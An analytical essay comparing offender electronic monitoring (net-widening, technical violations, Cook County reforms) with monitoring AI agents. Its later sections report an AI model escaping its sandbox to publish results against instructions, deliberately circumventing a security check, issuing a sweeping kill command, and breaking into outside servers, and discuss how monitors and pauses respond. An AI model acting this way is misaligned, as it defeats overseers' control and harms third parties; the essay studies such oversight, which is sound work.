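Supporters of monitoring have argued that programmes need to begin with low-risk people to win public trust, and can then move on to people who would otherwise be in prison. That is a reasonable plan, but it didn't happen at Pride, Inc., one of the largest and longest-running programmes of the time. Traffic and alcohol offenders made up 94.2% of its participants at the start and 91.7% seven years later.

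A low *s* also weakens the financial case for monitoring. At the Chicago prices from the previous section, $150 a day for jail and $15 for a monitor, a programme breaks even when *s* exceeds *v* by 10 percentage points. But most of a jail's costs are for staff, and those costs stay the same until the county closes a wing. If an empty place saves only $30 a day, *s* has to exceed *v* by 50 points, and neither column of the table comes close to that. A pilot in Ontario cost $216,000 more than incarceration would have.

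### San Francisco and Chicago

The number of people awaiting trial on monitors in San Francisco has risen 308% since 2020. Harvard Kennedy School attributes the rise to a court decision about defendants' ability to pay cash bail and about nonmonetary ways to release them.

A ruling like that could let people who can't raise bail wait at home with a monitor instead of in jail, but it could also put monitors on people who would have paid bail and gone home without one. Nobody seems to have published how many people fall into each group. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2023 finding that San Francisco's jail held more people than it had before monitoring expanded. This makes it less likely that monitoring replaced jail on a large scale, though the jail population also depends on how many people the police arrest and how long their cases take.

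Sandra Susan Smith studied the San Francisco programme, interviewing 66 defendants, and found that the devices made it harder to keep a job and maintain social ties. Smith sees major implications for the debate about net-widening. The interviews are good evidence of how a monitor burdens someone who would otherwise have been free, but they can't show how many such people there are.

Chicago has better evidence about where monitored people came from. Judges there used the 2013 monitoring bond sometimes in place of release and sometimes in place of jail, so *s* was above 0% and below 100%, which is still a wide range.

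By 2021, Cook County agencies were electronically monitoring more than 5,300 defendants before trial. The county's *Electronic Monitoring Review* (2022) calls this by far the largest caseload of any American city or county, and says that New York City and Los Angeles, with much larger court systems, had only hundreds. Zhang and colleagues give 1,284 for Los Angeles in 2021, so "hundreds" may be a little low. New York City set up a programme in 2020 with 50 devices and used it for five people in two years.

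Other cities might have been jailing people like those Chicago monitored, and part of Chicago's growth came from an effort to get people out of jail during the pandemic, so it doesn't follow that most of Chicago's monitored defendants could have gone home without a monitor. The review recommends checking every active order and moving people to lighter supervision when their risk and conduct allow it. Such a check would identify people who never needed a monitor, which would give a rough estimate of how many more people monitoring had brought under supervision.

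### Choosing people who already have a prison sentence

Eligibility rules for monitoring strongly affect *s*. In Sweden, only people with a prison sentence could apply. The 30-point fall in imprisonment there is direct evidence of replacement, because Grenet and colleagues measured how many people went to prison rather than inferring it from who wore a device. New South Wales had a similar safeguard, since the decision on custody came first.

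Judges can still unintentionally get around a rule like this by imposing more short prison sentences once people can serve them at home, as may have happened in Norway. An evaluation therefore has to compare the number of prison sentences before and after the change, as well as check that everyone on a monitor was sentenced to prison.

The safeguard is harder to apply before trial, when there is no sentence yet. Chicago Appleseed's *The Impact of the Pretrial Fairness Act on Electronic Monitoring* describes how Illinois has tried to limit pretrial monitoring in other ways, with a law that requires a higher level of risk before a judge can order a monitor and a review every 60 days. The higher standard should raise *s*, because the lowest-risk defendants are the most likely to have been released anyway. The reviews should shorten the time people spend on monitors they don't need.

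### Could electronic sentences empty the prisons?

Robinson and Seaman (2024), in *Electronic Prison*, want monitoring to replace prison on a much larger scale. They argue that earlier efforts to reduce imprisonment failed because the public wants serious crimes punished and saw the alternatives as too lenient. They propose an electronic sentence that the public would consider as harsh as prison, with tracking, home confinement and sometimes a body camera. A commission would use public opinion research to decide how much time on a monitor equals a given prison term. In their examples, two years in prison equals four years on a monitor. The offender could choose prison instead, either at the start or at any time during the electronic sentence.

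They see net-widening as a reason to run the system carefully, not to reject it. They also think some of it would be fair, because courts often have to choose between prison and probation, and some people on probation therefore get less punishment than they deserve. An electronic sentence would correct that. They argue that even extreme net-widening would be a minor drawback compared with the benefit of releasing perhaps half or more of the prison population.

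The arithmetic supports them if the programme is that large. Suppose 650,000 of America's 1.3 million prisoners move to monitors, and courts also put monitors on 650,000 people who would have been on probation. Then *s* is 50%, and if *v* is 15%, the number in custody still falls by 455,000.

But it would be difficult to reach half the prison population. Robinson and Seaman want to start with non-violent offenders, but they cite 62% of state prisoners as having committed at least one violent crime, so non-violent prisoners alone couldn't make up half. Programmes would have to take on violent offenders too, and the history of Pride, Inc. suggests that they don't automatically move on to harder cases.

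Longer sentences (Cohen's thinner mesh) would also increase supervision, even if *s* were 100%. If courts sentence 100 people a year to two years in prison, about 200 are inside at any time. If those people instead serve four years on monitors, about 400 are under supervision, although the courts sentence no more people than before. Longer sentences also reduce the savings. On Robinson and Seaman's deliberately high estimate, a monitor costs $10,000 a year and prison costs more than $30,000, so monitoring is about two thirds cheaper. But four years on a monitor cost $40,000 and two years in prison cost about $60,000, so each sentence saves only about a third.

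In *Carceral Surveillance and the Dangers of “Better-than-Incarceration” Reasoning*, James Kilgore, Emmett Sanders and Kate Weisburd reject the comparison with prison as a general defence of monitoring. Sanders spent three months on a monitor after more than 22 years in Illinois prisons. They accept that a day on a monitor may be better than a day in a bad jail, but object that the comparison assumes the person would otherwise have been in jail and leaves out the option of release without a monitor. A defence lawyer may have to ask for a monitor because the client is in a cell, but a judge or a legislator can always choose freedom. The three writers also doubt that a choice between monitoring and prison is free enough to justify whatever conditions come with the monitor.

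They go too far when they write that it is impossible to know with any confidence who would otherwise be incarcerated. That is true of a particular defendant, but comparisons between judges or courts can provide an estimate for a group. The Niskanen Center's *A Step in the Right Detection* calls for field trials of redesigned monitoring programmes, and a trial that gave monitors to some courts and not others could measure *s* as well as its other outcomes.

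The two sides disagree less about the facts than it first appears. Robinson and Seaman defend a proposed sentence for convicted people and say that pretrial monitoring is a separate question, while Kilgore and colleagues mostly criticise existing programmes, including pretrial ones. They do disagree about whether stricter supervision for someone who would have been on probation is a harm or a correction, and no estimate of *s* can settle that.

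### Does monitoring lead companies to give more agents access?

Net-widening reduces people's freedom, but the concern with AI agents is that monitoring gives the agents more freedom. A company might let an agent work on live systems because it has a monitor, when it would otherwise have kept the agent in a sandbox or not used one at all.

The number of agents that can act on the world has grown. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, covers 177,436 publicly available agent tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software. Stein sorted them into tools for reading information, tools for reasoning about it, and action tools, which change something, for example by editing a file, sending an email or making a payment. Action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads between November 2024 and February 2026.

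This figure is a share of downloads. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) reports it as a rise in the share of action tools, without mentioning downloads, but only 36% of the published tools were action tools. Monthly downloads of all tools rose from about 80,000 in January 2025 to 14 million in February 2026, so downloads of every kind of tool grew sharply, including the tools agents use to read.

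Downloads are an imperfect measure of use. A developer might install a tool once and run it 10,000 times, or never run it, and many downloads may be from developers trying things out. Stein could match download figures to only about a fifth of the servers (the packages that contain the tools) and had to count each download of a server as one use of every tool in it. Most importantly for confinement, the action category includes tools that run code inside a sandbox, so a rise in action tools doesn't necessarily mean a rise in unconfined agents.

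Agents also seem to be getting access to less restricted environments. Much of the growth came from general-purpose tools that let an agent control a web browser or a whole computer. The number of servers with payment tools rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. But most action tools were for moderate-stakes work, such as administering computer systems. Stein also cites a survey in which 68% of organisations using agents typically allowed no more than ten steps before a human intervened.

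None of this shows that monitoring caused the growth. Models improved a great deal over the same period, and the protocol was new in November 2024, so some rapid growth was likely regardless of safety measures. Srikumar and Nguyen argue that the infrastructure for monitoring agents at scale isn't yet mature. If they are right, many companies gave agents more access without good monitoring, and monitoring can't be why they did. The best evidence for a causal link comes from only two developers, both with unusually elaborate monitoring. Anthropic cites better safeguards as part of its reason for allowing access it would have refused a year earlier, and OpenAI cites monitoring results when it argues that a model is safe to use.

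A large company could test whether monitoring widens agents' access to live systems. It could offer a new monitor to half its teams, chosen at random, and count how many agents each half allows onto those systems over the next six months. If the teams offered the monitor allow many more, the monitor is widening access.

Monitoring could increase total harm substantially, even if it makes each agent safer, by leading companies to run more agents unconfined. Suppose a company runs 100 unconfined agents, each causing an average of $2,000 of damage a year, for a total of $200,000. Monitoring halves the damage to $1,000 per agent. Reassured, the company triples the number of unconfined agents to 300, and total damage rises by half, to $300,000 a year.

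Whether monitoring reduces total harm depends on a share much like *s*, which is the share *u* of monitored agents that would have had the same access without a monitor. If the rest would have stayed in sandboxes and done no damage, monitoring reduces total harm only if *u* is greater than the share of the damage that the monitor fails to prevent. In the example, *u* is one third and half the damage remains, so total harm rises. A monitor that prevented 80% of the damage would reduce the total to $120,000, even with 300 agents.

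The obvious reply is that the agents also do useful work. If each agent does $5,000 worth of work a year, the original 100 do $500,000 of work and $200,000 of damage, for a net gain of $300,000. The 300 monitored agents do $1.5 million of work and $300,000 of damage, for a net gain of $1.2 million. Total damage rises by half, but the net gain quadruples, so the company would be foolish to go back to the original 100.

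That reply is strong when the damage is small, frequent and falls on the company that chose to take the risk. It is weaker when one rare failure could outweigh years of useful work, because almost everyone's actual result might then be far from the average of $1,000 per agent. It is weaker still when the damage falls on someone else. The company would get the benefit of all $1.5 million of work, but if an agent deleted a customer's records or broke into another firm's servers, much of the loss would fall on people who had no say in how many agents the company ran.

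## What happens when a monitor reports a broken rule?

A report of a broken rule can lead to anything from a phone call to prison, and the response largely determines whether monitoring keeps people out of custody. American courts and agencies have often responded with custody. According to figures cited by Pew Charitable Trusts (2019), technical violations account for almost one in four admissions to state prison and cost $2.8 billion a year. The figures cover everyone on probation and parole, most of whom don't wear a monitor. Some of the violators had probably committed new crimes that prosecutors chose not to charge.

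### How monitoring leads to custody

Monitoring usually comes with extra rules, and it detects more of the occasions when people break them. If courts go on treating each recorded violation as they did before, more people end up in custody:

returns to custody = people × violations per person × chance of detection × chance that a detected violation leads to custody

Suppose 100 people on ordinary probation each break a rule four times a year. Their officers notice 10% of the violations, and judges jail people for 10% of those. That makes 40 recorded violations and four returns to custody. With monitors, the same people have more rules to follow and each break a rule eight times a year, and the devices detect half of the violations. That makes 400 recorded violations and 40 returns. Returns have risen tenfold, though nobody has become more dangerous and the judges are no stricter. To get back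 to four, the judges would have to jail people for only 1% of recorded violations.

The rules in real programmes make this easy to believe. In the agency records that Weisburd collected, people on monitors had between 6 and 58 rules, compared with about a dozen for people on probation or parole without a monitor. Many agencies require wearers to charge the device for two to four hours a day, and agencies in seven states forbid charging it while they sleep. In Washington, D.C., failing to keep the device charged is a crime.

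The policies that explain how to get permission to leave home require at least 24 to 48 hours' notice, which is too long for someone whose child falls ill or whose boss changes a shift. In Louisville, Kentucky, people who are told to stay inside can't go onto the porch or take out the rubbish. Milwaukee allows one hour a week for groceries. Fees range from $1.50 to $47 a day, and most of the records don't explain what happens to people who can't pay.

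Most of the policies also don't specify which violations could lead to custody. Few explain how to contest a reported violation, and very few cover faulty equipment. An uncharged device could put someone back in jail, according to George Washington University's summary of the same research, *Study casts doubt on electronic ankle monitors as alternative to incarceration* (2021). In practice, a sensible officer may overlook a flat battery despite the written rules, but the wearer then depends on that officer's judgment.

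### The largest experiment on closer supervision

The best evidence on this path to custody predates the spread of GPS monitors. Between 1986 and 1991, 14 programmes in nine US states tried intensive supervision, in which people on probation or parole met their officers more often, took unannounced drug tests and faced stricter enforcement of the rules. Some programmes also used electronic monitoring. Petersilia and Turner (1993), in *Evaluating Intensive Supervision Probation/Parole*, randomly assigned about 2,000 people to these programmes or to a comparison group, which in most places received routine supervision. None of the participants had a current conviction for a violent crime.

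| Within one year | Intensive supervision | Comparison group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arrested | 37% | 33% |
| Committed a technical violation | 65% | 38% |
| Returned to prison | 24% | 15% |

The arrest and violation rates for the comparison group come from only eight of the sites, so the two columns aren't perfectly comparable. Even so, the table shows no clear benefit to public safety. People under intensive supervision were arrested slightly more often, and the conviction rates didn't differ. As in Chicago, closer supervision may have detected more crime without changing how much people committed.

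The source of the extra prisoners is clearest in Houston, where the programme roughly doubled meetings with officers, from about two a month to four. Technical violations rose from 33% to 81%, while arrests hardly differed. About 21% of the intensive group went back to prison for technical violations, compared with 4% of people on routine parole. That 17-point gap more than explains the overall difference in returns to prison, 35% against 20%.

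Most of the other sites fit this explanation. In the three Georgia programmes, officers saw the comparison group about as often as the intensive group, and violations didn't differ significantly. In Los Angeles, however, violations rose only from 57% to 61%, even though meetings rose from fewer than one a month to four. The main exception on crime is Ventura, California, where police arrested 32% of the intensive group and 53% of the comparison group. One such result among 14 sites could be luck, but it is a reason not to conclude that close supervision never deters anyone.

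In the 12 programmes that added intensive supervision to probation or parole, it cost about $7,200 per person for the year, compared with $4,700 for the comparison group, even though it was meant to save money. The cost was higher partly because so many people went back to custody. In Oregon, a quarter of the people who could have joined a programme instead of going to prison chose prison. Prisons there were so crowded that someone sentenced to a year might be released much sooner, whereas the supervision would last the full year.

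An experiment in Philadelphia tested the opposite change, giving low-risk people less supervision than usual. According to CrimeSolutions, a US Department of Justice database that rates programmes, there is no evidence that the reduction affected their later crime. At least for low-risk people, much of the supervision seems to produce violations while preventing little crime.

### Do broken rules predict crime?

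Sending rule-breakers to prison would make more sense if they were about to commit crimes. A missed drug test might be an early sign that someone's life is falling apart, and officials often justify revocation on those grounds.

In the California and Texas programmes, Petersilia and Turner found that people who had committed technical violations were no more likely than others to be arrested for new crimes, which suggests that the violations weren't much of a warning. But some of the violators were sent to prison for their violations, and had little chance of being arrested for a new crime there. If prison stopped one of them from committing a burglary, the arrest records would not show that the violation had been a warning.

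A reform that leaves violators at home can get around this problem. Suppose a court imprisons 20 of every 100 probationers for breaking rules, and 30 of the 100 commit new crimes. Then the law changes so that the 20 stay at home, and the number who commit new crimes rises to 38. If nothing else has changed, prison would have prevented eight of the 20, or 40%, from offending.

North Carolina made this kind of change in 2011, when it cut back the use of prison for technical violations of probation. Rose (2021), in *Who Gets a Second Chance?*, estimates from it that 40% of rule-breakers would go on to commit crimes if they were spared harsh punishment. (That the real figure matches the example is deliberate; the other numbers are invented.)

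So broken rules do help predict later crime, and the correlation in California and Texas probably understated how much. But at a rate of 40%, a court that imprisons 100 rule-breakers prevents 40 of them from committing crimes, at least for a while, and locks up 60 who wouldn't have committed any. Whether that is acceptable depends on how serious the 40 people's crimes would have been and how long all 100 spend in prison.

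Breaking some rules also predicts reoffending better than breaking others. Rose finds that rules about paying fees and fines are ineffective at identifying likely reoffenders and drive much of the racial difference in the rules' effects. Black probationers break technical rules significantly more often than white probationers. That gap could be justified on efficiency grounds only if Black probationers' crimes did roughly twice as much social harm as white probationers' crimes. A court could therefore stop revoking probation over unpaid fees and lose very little warning of crime. The same may be true of rules about charging an ankle monitor's battery, though Rose studied probation rules in general, not ankle monitors.

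Washington State had tried something similar decades earlier. Its legislature barred prison as a punishment for technical violations and capped the penalty at 60 days in jail. State officials told Petersilia and Turner that revocations had fallen and arrests for new crimes had stayed roughly the same, but nobody had yet done a study to check. Doleac and LaForest (2022) reviewed studies of cause and effect in probation and parole and described the good evidence as "extremely limited".

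### The case for swift, certain and mild penalties

Another option is to punish every violation, but lightly. The Niskanen Center argues that harsh penalties are partly why people break so many rules. Revocation requires a hearing and a prison bed, so officials use it sparingly and most violations go unpunished. People notice and break more rules, which makes each violation even less likely to be punished.

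Suppose an office can handle 20 sanctions a month. If its clients commit 25 violations, each one carries an 80% chance of punishment, which may be enough to keep the number low. If they commit 200, the chance is 10%, and they have little reason to stop. The same office can end up in either situation without any change in staff. Niskanen proposes short curfews, enforced by a monitor, as the first response. A curfew can start the same day and needn't make anyone lose a job. Persistent violators would get brief custody under a fixed formula, so the penalty wouldn't depend on a discretionary hearing.

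Hawaii's Opportunity Probation with Enforcement, or HOPE, is the best-known programme of this type. A judge first warns each probationer in open court that every violation will have consequences. A failed drug test or missed appointment then leads quickly to a short stay in jail. In *Managing Drug Involved Probationers with Swift and Certain Sanctions*, Hawken and Kleiman (2009) studied 493 probationers with an elevated risk of breaking the rules and randomly assigned two thirds of them to HOPE.

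After a year, HOPE participants were 55% less likely than people on ordinary probation to be arrested for a new crime, 72% less likely to use drugs and 61% less likely to skip appointments, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The Hawaii Opportunity Probation with Enforcement Project*. The National Institute of Justice adds that they were 53% less likely to have their probation revoked, and that they served or were sentenced to 48% fewer days in custody. They spent about as many days in jail for violations as the comparison group, but in shorter, more frequent stays. The reduction came from prison, where they spent about a third as many days.

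Later trials were much less encouraging. *Outcome Findings from the HOPE Demonstration Field Experiment* covers more than 1,500 people, also randomly assigned, in four places outside Hawaii, and finds no significant overall reduction in arrests. It cites a Delaware trial that showed no positive effects and a 76-month follow-up of the original Hawaii participants that found smaller benefits. An unusually committed judge may have contributed to the first trial's results, or the effect may have been smaller than it first appeared.

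These trials weaken the claim that swift penalties reduce crime. They do less to weaken the claim that mild penalties avoid escalation, because that is partly a matter of arithmetic. In the example with 400 recorded violations, suppose each of the 40 returns to custody lasts 90 days, for a total of 3,600 days. If every violation instead led to two days in jail, the total would be 800 days, even if nobody's behaviour improved. But many people could lose their jobs because of those 400 short stays. And if judges still revoke the supervision of people who keep breaking the rules, much of the reduction in custody days disappears.

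### Illinois changes the rules

Illinois tried to reduce both the number of violations and the penalties for them. Besides requiring 60-day reviews, its Pretrial Fairness Act guarantees people on pretrial monitors time outside at least two days a week, for things like shopping and medical appointments. The Act also makes it harder to charge someone with "escape", the offence of leaving the permitted area.

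Before the reform, an escape charge could be worse for a defendant than the case that had led to the monitor. One man received a ten-year sentence for escape because he took a shower in his sister's flat, in the same building as his own, even though the court had acquitted him of the original drug charges. He had served five years by the time appeal judges unanimously overturned the conviction in 2023. Courts also had to add any escape sentence to the sentence for the original charge, so prosecutors could offer to drop the escape charge in return for a guilty plea.

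From July 2021, the law made prosecutors wait until someone had been missing for 48 hours before charging them with escape. Since December 2022, prosecutors have instead had to show that the person meant to evade prosecution. In a report for the advocacy group Chicago Appleseed, Segal, Leito and colleagues (2025) found that felony escape charges in Cook County fell from more than 500 in 2020 to just over 100 in 2023. The number of people on monitors didn't fall nearly as much, so the change in the law is the most likely explanation. This doesn't mean that fewer people left home without permission, since many who did no longer met the definition of escape.

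Segal and colleagues point out that crime in Chicago has fallen since the reform. This is only weak evidence that the reform was harmless, because a few hundred escape charges could hardly affect a whole city's crime rate.

The guaranteed time outside has mostly worked. Before it, one person waited three months for permission to go to a grocery store. In the sheriff's programme, it was still hard to get permission for anything beyond the two days, and people had to reapply every 30 days. One man who had worked at the same place for two years lost his job after the sheriff's office suddenly stopped approving his schedule. The county has since begun closing that programme and moving its cases to the court's own, where each person deals with one officer and permission is easier to get.

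The 60-day reviews have largely failed. Defence lawyers described judges who held no review unless someone reminded them, and then spent about 30 seconds on it. One person who spent more than a year on a monitor had never heard of the requirement. The sheriff's records show no jump in people coming off monitors at around 60 days, as there should be if the reviews were working. Some lawyers don't ask for a review, because a reform made time on a monitor count as custody, and a client who comes off the monitor stops earning credit towards a possible prison sentence.

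Much of this evidence comes from 17 interviews in late 2023, nine of them with people who had been on monitors, and from a group that campaigns against monitoring. The interviews can't show how common each problem is, but the figures on escape charges and lengths of stay come from official records. The two kinds of reform probably had different results because the escape rule took a power away from prosecutors, whereas the review rule gave busy judges extra work with no penalty for skipping it. Segal and colleagues now recommend that restrictions end automatically after a period of good conduct, without a judge's approval.

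### What a developer can do about a flag

When an AI monitor flags an agent, the developer can stop the task, cut the agent's access, retrain the model or pause its deployment.

The mildest response is to stop the task, which usually means losing only some work. The developer might also cut the agent's access by withdrawing its login to a database or returning it to a sandbox. Retraining changes the model, but penalising the behaviour that the monitor flags could also teach the model to hide that behaviour. Pausing deployment stops every copy of the model, including those that have done nothing wrong. Buenos Aires took a comparable step when it suspended its whole monitoring programme after one man committed murders.

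Court officials may be too quick to revoke someone's release because that person suffers most of the consequences, whereas a developer may be too slow to pause a useful model because pausing it hurts the developer itself. The developer also decides what counts as a violation, and can reduce the number of alerts by making its monitor less sensitive.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case in which the company did pause. The model could work on its own for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. Some of OpenAI's staff were using it under monitoring when it began to misbehave in ways the company's tests hadn't revealed. It often kept trying when it reached the limits of its sandbox, whereas earlier models had usually given up.

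In one case, OpenAI had told the model to post its results only on an internal channel, while the benchmark's rules called for public submission. The model found a way out of its sandbox and published the results. In another case, it tried to obtain solutions that other systems had submitted privately, and deliberately got around a security check that had blocked it. Each step could look acceptable on its own, so a monitor that judged one action at a time could miss their combined effect.

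OpenAI withdrew the model from internal use and made four changes before restoring limited access. It built new tests from the incidents. It had found that models tended to lose track of their instructions over long sessions, so it trained the model to remember them better. It added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session. It also gave users a better view of what the model was doing.

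OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. By 20 July 2026, several weeks after access resumed, OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention.

This is encouraging, but the test wasn't demanding. OpenAI gives no catch rate, and the replays used situations much like those that had shaped the safeguards. A new kind of misbehaviour would be harder to catch. The severity ratings are also debatable. In one case rated low, the model issued a command that could have shut down every process it had permission to stop, and the command failed only because it timed out. The case looks minor only if it is rated by its outcome rather than by what the model attempted.

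The new monitor also leaves a decision to the user, who can inspect a paused session and let it continue if the alert was false. This avoids the escalation that follows from a rigid rule. But the user wants the task finished, and resuming the agent may be the quickest way to finish it. OpenAI says the first version was deliberately cautious and that it has since been reducing unnecessary interruptions. As with the judge who jails people for 1% of violations instead of 10%, this could be a sensible correction or a gradual loss of protection, depending on which alerts OpenAI removes.

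### Are small breaches a warning?

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for pausing the model and publishing what had happened, but thought it should not have put the model back to work. In his view, the safeguards catch the model's attempts to get around restrictions but don't remove whatever makes it try, and a more capable successor will be better at evading restrictions. He thinks the model should permanently lose its access, just as an employee who kept doing this would be fired.

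Much of the disagreement is about what caused the breaches. Better memory should help if the model lost track of its instructions during a long session, which is a bit like missing an appointment, but it won't solve the problem if the model knew about the restriction and put the task first. Mowshowitz doubts that forgetting was the main cause, and the case of the security check supports him. The model wrote, both to the user and in its reasoning, that it was trying to get around the check, so it can't have forgotten the check was there.

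This suggests separating two kinds of breach. An agent that requests a blocked website because its task mentions the address has broken a rule, but the rule may have created the whole problem, much as a charging rule creates charging violations. An agent that recognises a block and looks for a way past it has given evidence of how it will treat other limits. Logging both as "policy violations" would be like counting unpaid fees together with the violations that predict crime.

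There is some evidence that an agent's smaller breaches reflect its general behaviour. OpenAI found that when it improved a model's performance on tests built from real incidents, the model also behaved more safely in use. That would be surprising if the incidents had been one-off accidents unrelated to the model's general behaviour. In the same month that OpenAI published this account, its models escaped a different sandbox and broke into Hugging Face's servers, which was far more serious than publishing a benchmark result. The two events fit the idea that persistence in getting past small restrictions leads to larger breaches. But they are one sequence at one company, so they can't show how often larger breaches follow smaller ones.

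A developer could measure this more directly than a court can. Rose had to wait for a state to change its law before learning what rule-breakers would do if nobody locked them up. A developer can run an agent in a simulated copy of its workplace, let it continue after a minor breach, and record whether it then attempts something serious.

Suppose the developer runs 1,000 such sessions. In 100 of them the agent commits a minor breach, and in five of those it later attempts serious harm. It also attempts serious harm in nine of the other 900. A minor breach is a useful warning, because a serious attempt is five times as likely in sessions that have one (5% compared with 1%). But if the developer stopped every session after a minor breach, it would prevent only five of the 14 serious attempts and interrupt 95 sessions that would have ended harmlessly.

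A court could not defend locking up 95 harmless people to stop five, but a developer can act on much weaker warnings, because stopping 95 harmless sessions may only waste a few hours of computing and annoy some engineers. That applies only to the milder responses. Pausing the whole deployment on the same evidence would be expensive, but it might still be justified because every session runs on the same model. The nine serious attempts with no earlier breach also came from that model, and cutting off the sessions that had broken a rule would not have prevented them.

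## Does an alert lead to action before harm is done?

An alert does not reliably lead to action before harm is done. Twice in a year, prosecutors in Chicago charged a man with a serious attack after officials had received reports that he was breaking the rules of his ankle monitor. OpenAI took nearly two months to record that one of its agents had broken into an Australian government website.

A monitor prevents harm only if it detects the act, the alert reaches someone, that person judges it real, and somebody intervenes in time. Suppose each step works 90% of the time, provided the earlier ones have worked. All four then work 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 66% of the time. If intervention succeeds only 20% of the time, the figure drops to 15%, and even a perfect detector would raise it only to 16%.

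An alert can leave very little time to act. When a defendant in Cook County comes within 2,500 feet of a protected person, a GPS device can alert both staff and that person. The defendant could cover that distance in about nine and a half minutes walking at three miles an hour, or in under a minute driving at 30. Under a minute is enough time for the protected person to lock a door, but probably not for the police to arrive.

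### False alarms on ankle monitors

Chicago Appleseed's *Cook County Electronic Monitoring Review* (2022) cites a University of Chicago analysis of the sheriff's monitoring programme. The analysis found that 80% of the outside contractor's alerts were false positives, and that 15% of the people on monitors had a false alert on any given day.

According to Cook County's own review, there was one investigator for every 18 people monitored, which implies about 2,400 people and 360 false flags a day. Only 30 to 40 investigators worked each shift, so each one on duty was responsible for 60 to 80 people. With three shifts a day, each investigator would get three or four false flags per shift. That is manageable if a call through the device settles most of them, but much less so if each one needs a visit.

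The sheriff also split the work between four organisations. One company supplied the devices, another ran the call centre and a third did repairs, while the sheriff's staff decided what to do about violations. In the court's separate programme, staff had to verify each alert by hand. Their computer system couldn't produce a report of confirmed violations, so managers had no easy way to find out how often an alert led to anything.

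False alarms also affected the people the monitors were supposed to protect. Domestic violence advocates told the county's reviewers that victims got so many false and unnecessary alerts that the benefits of monitoring didn't outweigh the problems.

Acting too readily on an alert is also a failure. The sheriff's staff could send people back to jail without asking a judge, and Chicago Appleseed reports that staff sometimes failed to tell the person's lawyer. As a result, people stayed in jail for 24 to 48 hours, and in one case for weeks.

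### From an alert to an arrest

The Circuit Court of Cook County took over all new monitoring cases in April 2025. Its pretrial division receives an average of 8,500 alerts a week, according to *Office of the Chief Judge Addresses Electronic Monitoring Procedures Following Recent Incident*. Pretrial officers can't arrest anyone, and may involve the police only when there is a clear threat to public safety, such as someone cutting off a device. About half of the violations they sent to court between April and September 2025 led to a petition to punish the person or revoke their release.

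The court had also been sending more serious alerts directly to prosecutors, but says it paused the practice after they raised concerns about the number of alerts. Eileen O'Neill Burke, the county's chief prosecutor, disputed that her office had asked for the pause, according to Particle News' *new cook county chief judge orders urgent review of electronic monitoring program* (2025).

In November 2025, a man on electronic monitoring allegedly set a woman on fire on a Chicago train. ABC7 Chicago's *Family IDs woman set on fire on CTA* reports that he had violated his curfew several times in the preceding days, and that an alert went out just after noon on the day of the attack, hours before it happened. *Roundup* (Miller, 2026) cites reporting by the news site CWB Chicago that the monitoring centre received several alerts but took no action that could have led to his arrest.

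At the time, an absence had to last 48 hours to count as a major violation, and officers then had up to 72 hours to report it, so a judge might not learn of it for five days. In January 2026 a new chief judge cut the threshold to three hours and required major violations to reach a judge within 24 hours. The new rules would still have been too slow for the alert on the day of the attack, and could have helped only if one of the earlier absences had lasted at least three hours.

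The Circuit Court of Cook County (2026) explains that the judge may continue the case, add conditions or issue a warrant, and that the police still have to find the person. In May 2026, 246 people, about 8% of everyone in the programme, had warrants for being absent without leave, according to The Center Square. The court also counts people as "absent" when their device has a dead battery or has lost its connection, so some of them may not have gone anywhere.

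Recorded absences rose after the change. The court attributes this to better detection, because the total number of alarms didn't rise. That is plausible given how far the threshold fell. But low batteries cause the most common type of violation, so a real increase in absences might not show up in the total.

### The killing of a Chicago transit worker

On 8 October 2026, someone fatally stabbed Julian Mobley, a janitor at a station on Chicago's Green Line. Prosecutors charged a 37-year-old man who was wearing an ankle monitor.

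Burke called the killing the latest example of a broken monitoring system, according to CBS News' *Cook County State's Attorney Eileen Burke says murder of CTA janitor proof* (2026). In a joint statement with the president of a transit workers' union, she said there was no effective monitoring or enforcement when someone went missing, and asked for a permanent change in the law. A state lawmaker also renewed a call to change the SAFE-T Act, according to Reed's *Calls for more transit safety, SAFE-T reform after CTA employee killed* (2026).

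The Coalition to End Money Bond replied in *State's Attorney Burke Obscures the Facts to Attack Pretrial Release* (2026) that the suspect was not on pretrial monitoring. He was on probation for retail theft, under a plea agreement with the prosecution. Burke had said that his violations were "repeatedly ignored because there is a lack of oversight". The Coalition answered that the probation department had alerted the court to every violation, and that when he missed a court date, the court promptly issued a warrant and sent it to the police.

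The suspect wore the monitor as a condition of probation in two felony matters. *CTA worker's killer was on ankle monitor despite repeated violations, prosecutors say* (Hecke, 2026) reports that prosecutors had tried at least four times to revoke his probation over alleged curfew violations. He had also absconded from two felony cases. So the monitoring system had detected violations and officials had reported them, but he was still free.

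So Burke is right that enforcement failed, but she is wrong to call the violations "ignored" when the probation department reported them and her own prosecutors took them to court. The Coalition is right that the Pretrial Fairness Act's monitoring rules didn't govern his monitor, but it goes too far in saying that the case has nothing to do with pretrial release, since he also had felony cases pending. Even a promptly issued warrant protects nobody until the police carry it out. Neither side explains why the judge left him on probation or how long the police had been looking for him.

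Better monitoring might not have prevented the killing. The usual curfew in Cook County runs from 7 p.m. to 7 a.m., and the stabbing happened in the afternoon. If he had that curfew, being at the station didn't violate his monitoring rules, and only an earlier arrest or revocation would have kept him away.

### Why single cases mislead

At 8,500 a week, there are about 440,000 alerts a year. Suppose 50 people on monitors commit a serious violent crime in a year, and ten alerts precede each crime. Then only 500 alerts, or roughly one in 900, come before violence. An officer has no easy way to tell those alerts from the rest when they arrive, even though they look like obvious warnings after a killing.

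The public also doesn't hear about attacks that a timely arrest prevented. Suppose better enforcement cut the 50 violent crimes to 30. Newspapers could still report a terrible case every couple of weeks, and each one would look like proof that monitoring had failed. A judge who saw only those cases might jail thousands of people who wouldn't have harmed anyone.

A story can also mislead in the other direction. The person who spent weeks in jail because nobody told a lawyer suffered an injustice, but this doesn't show that most returns to jail are unjust. A monitor can go a year without a disaster because nobody it monitored tried to do anything terrible.

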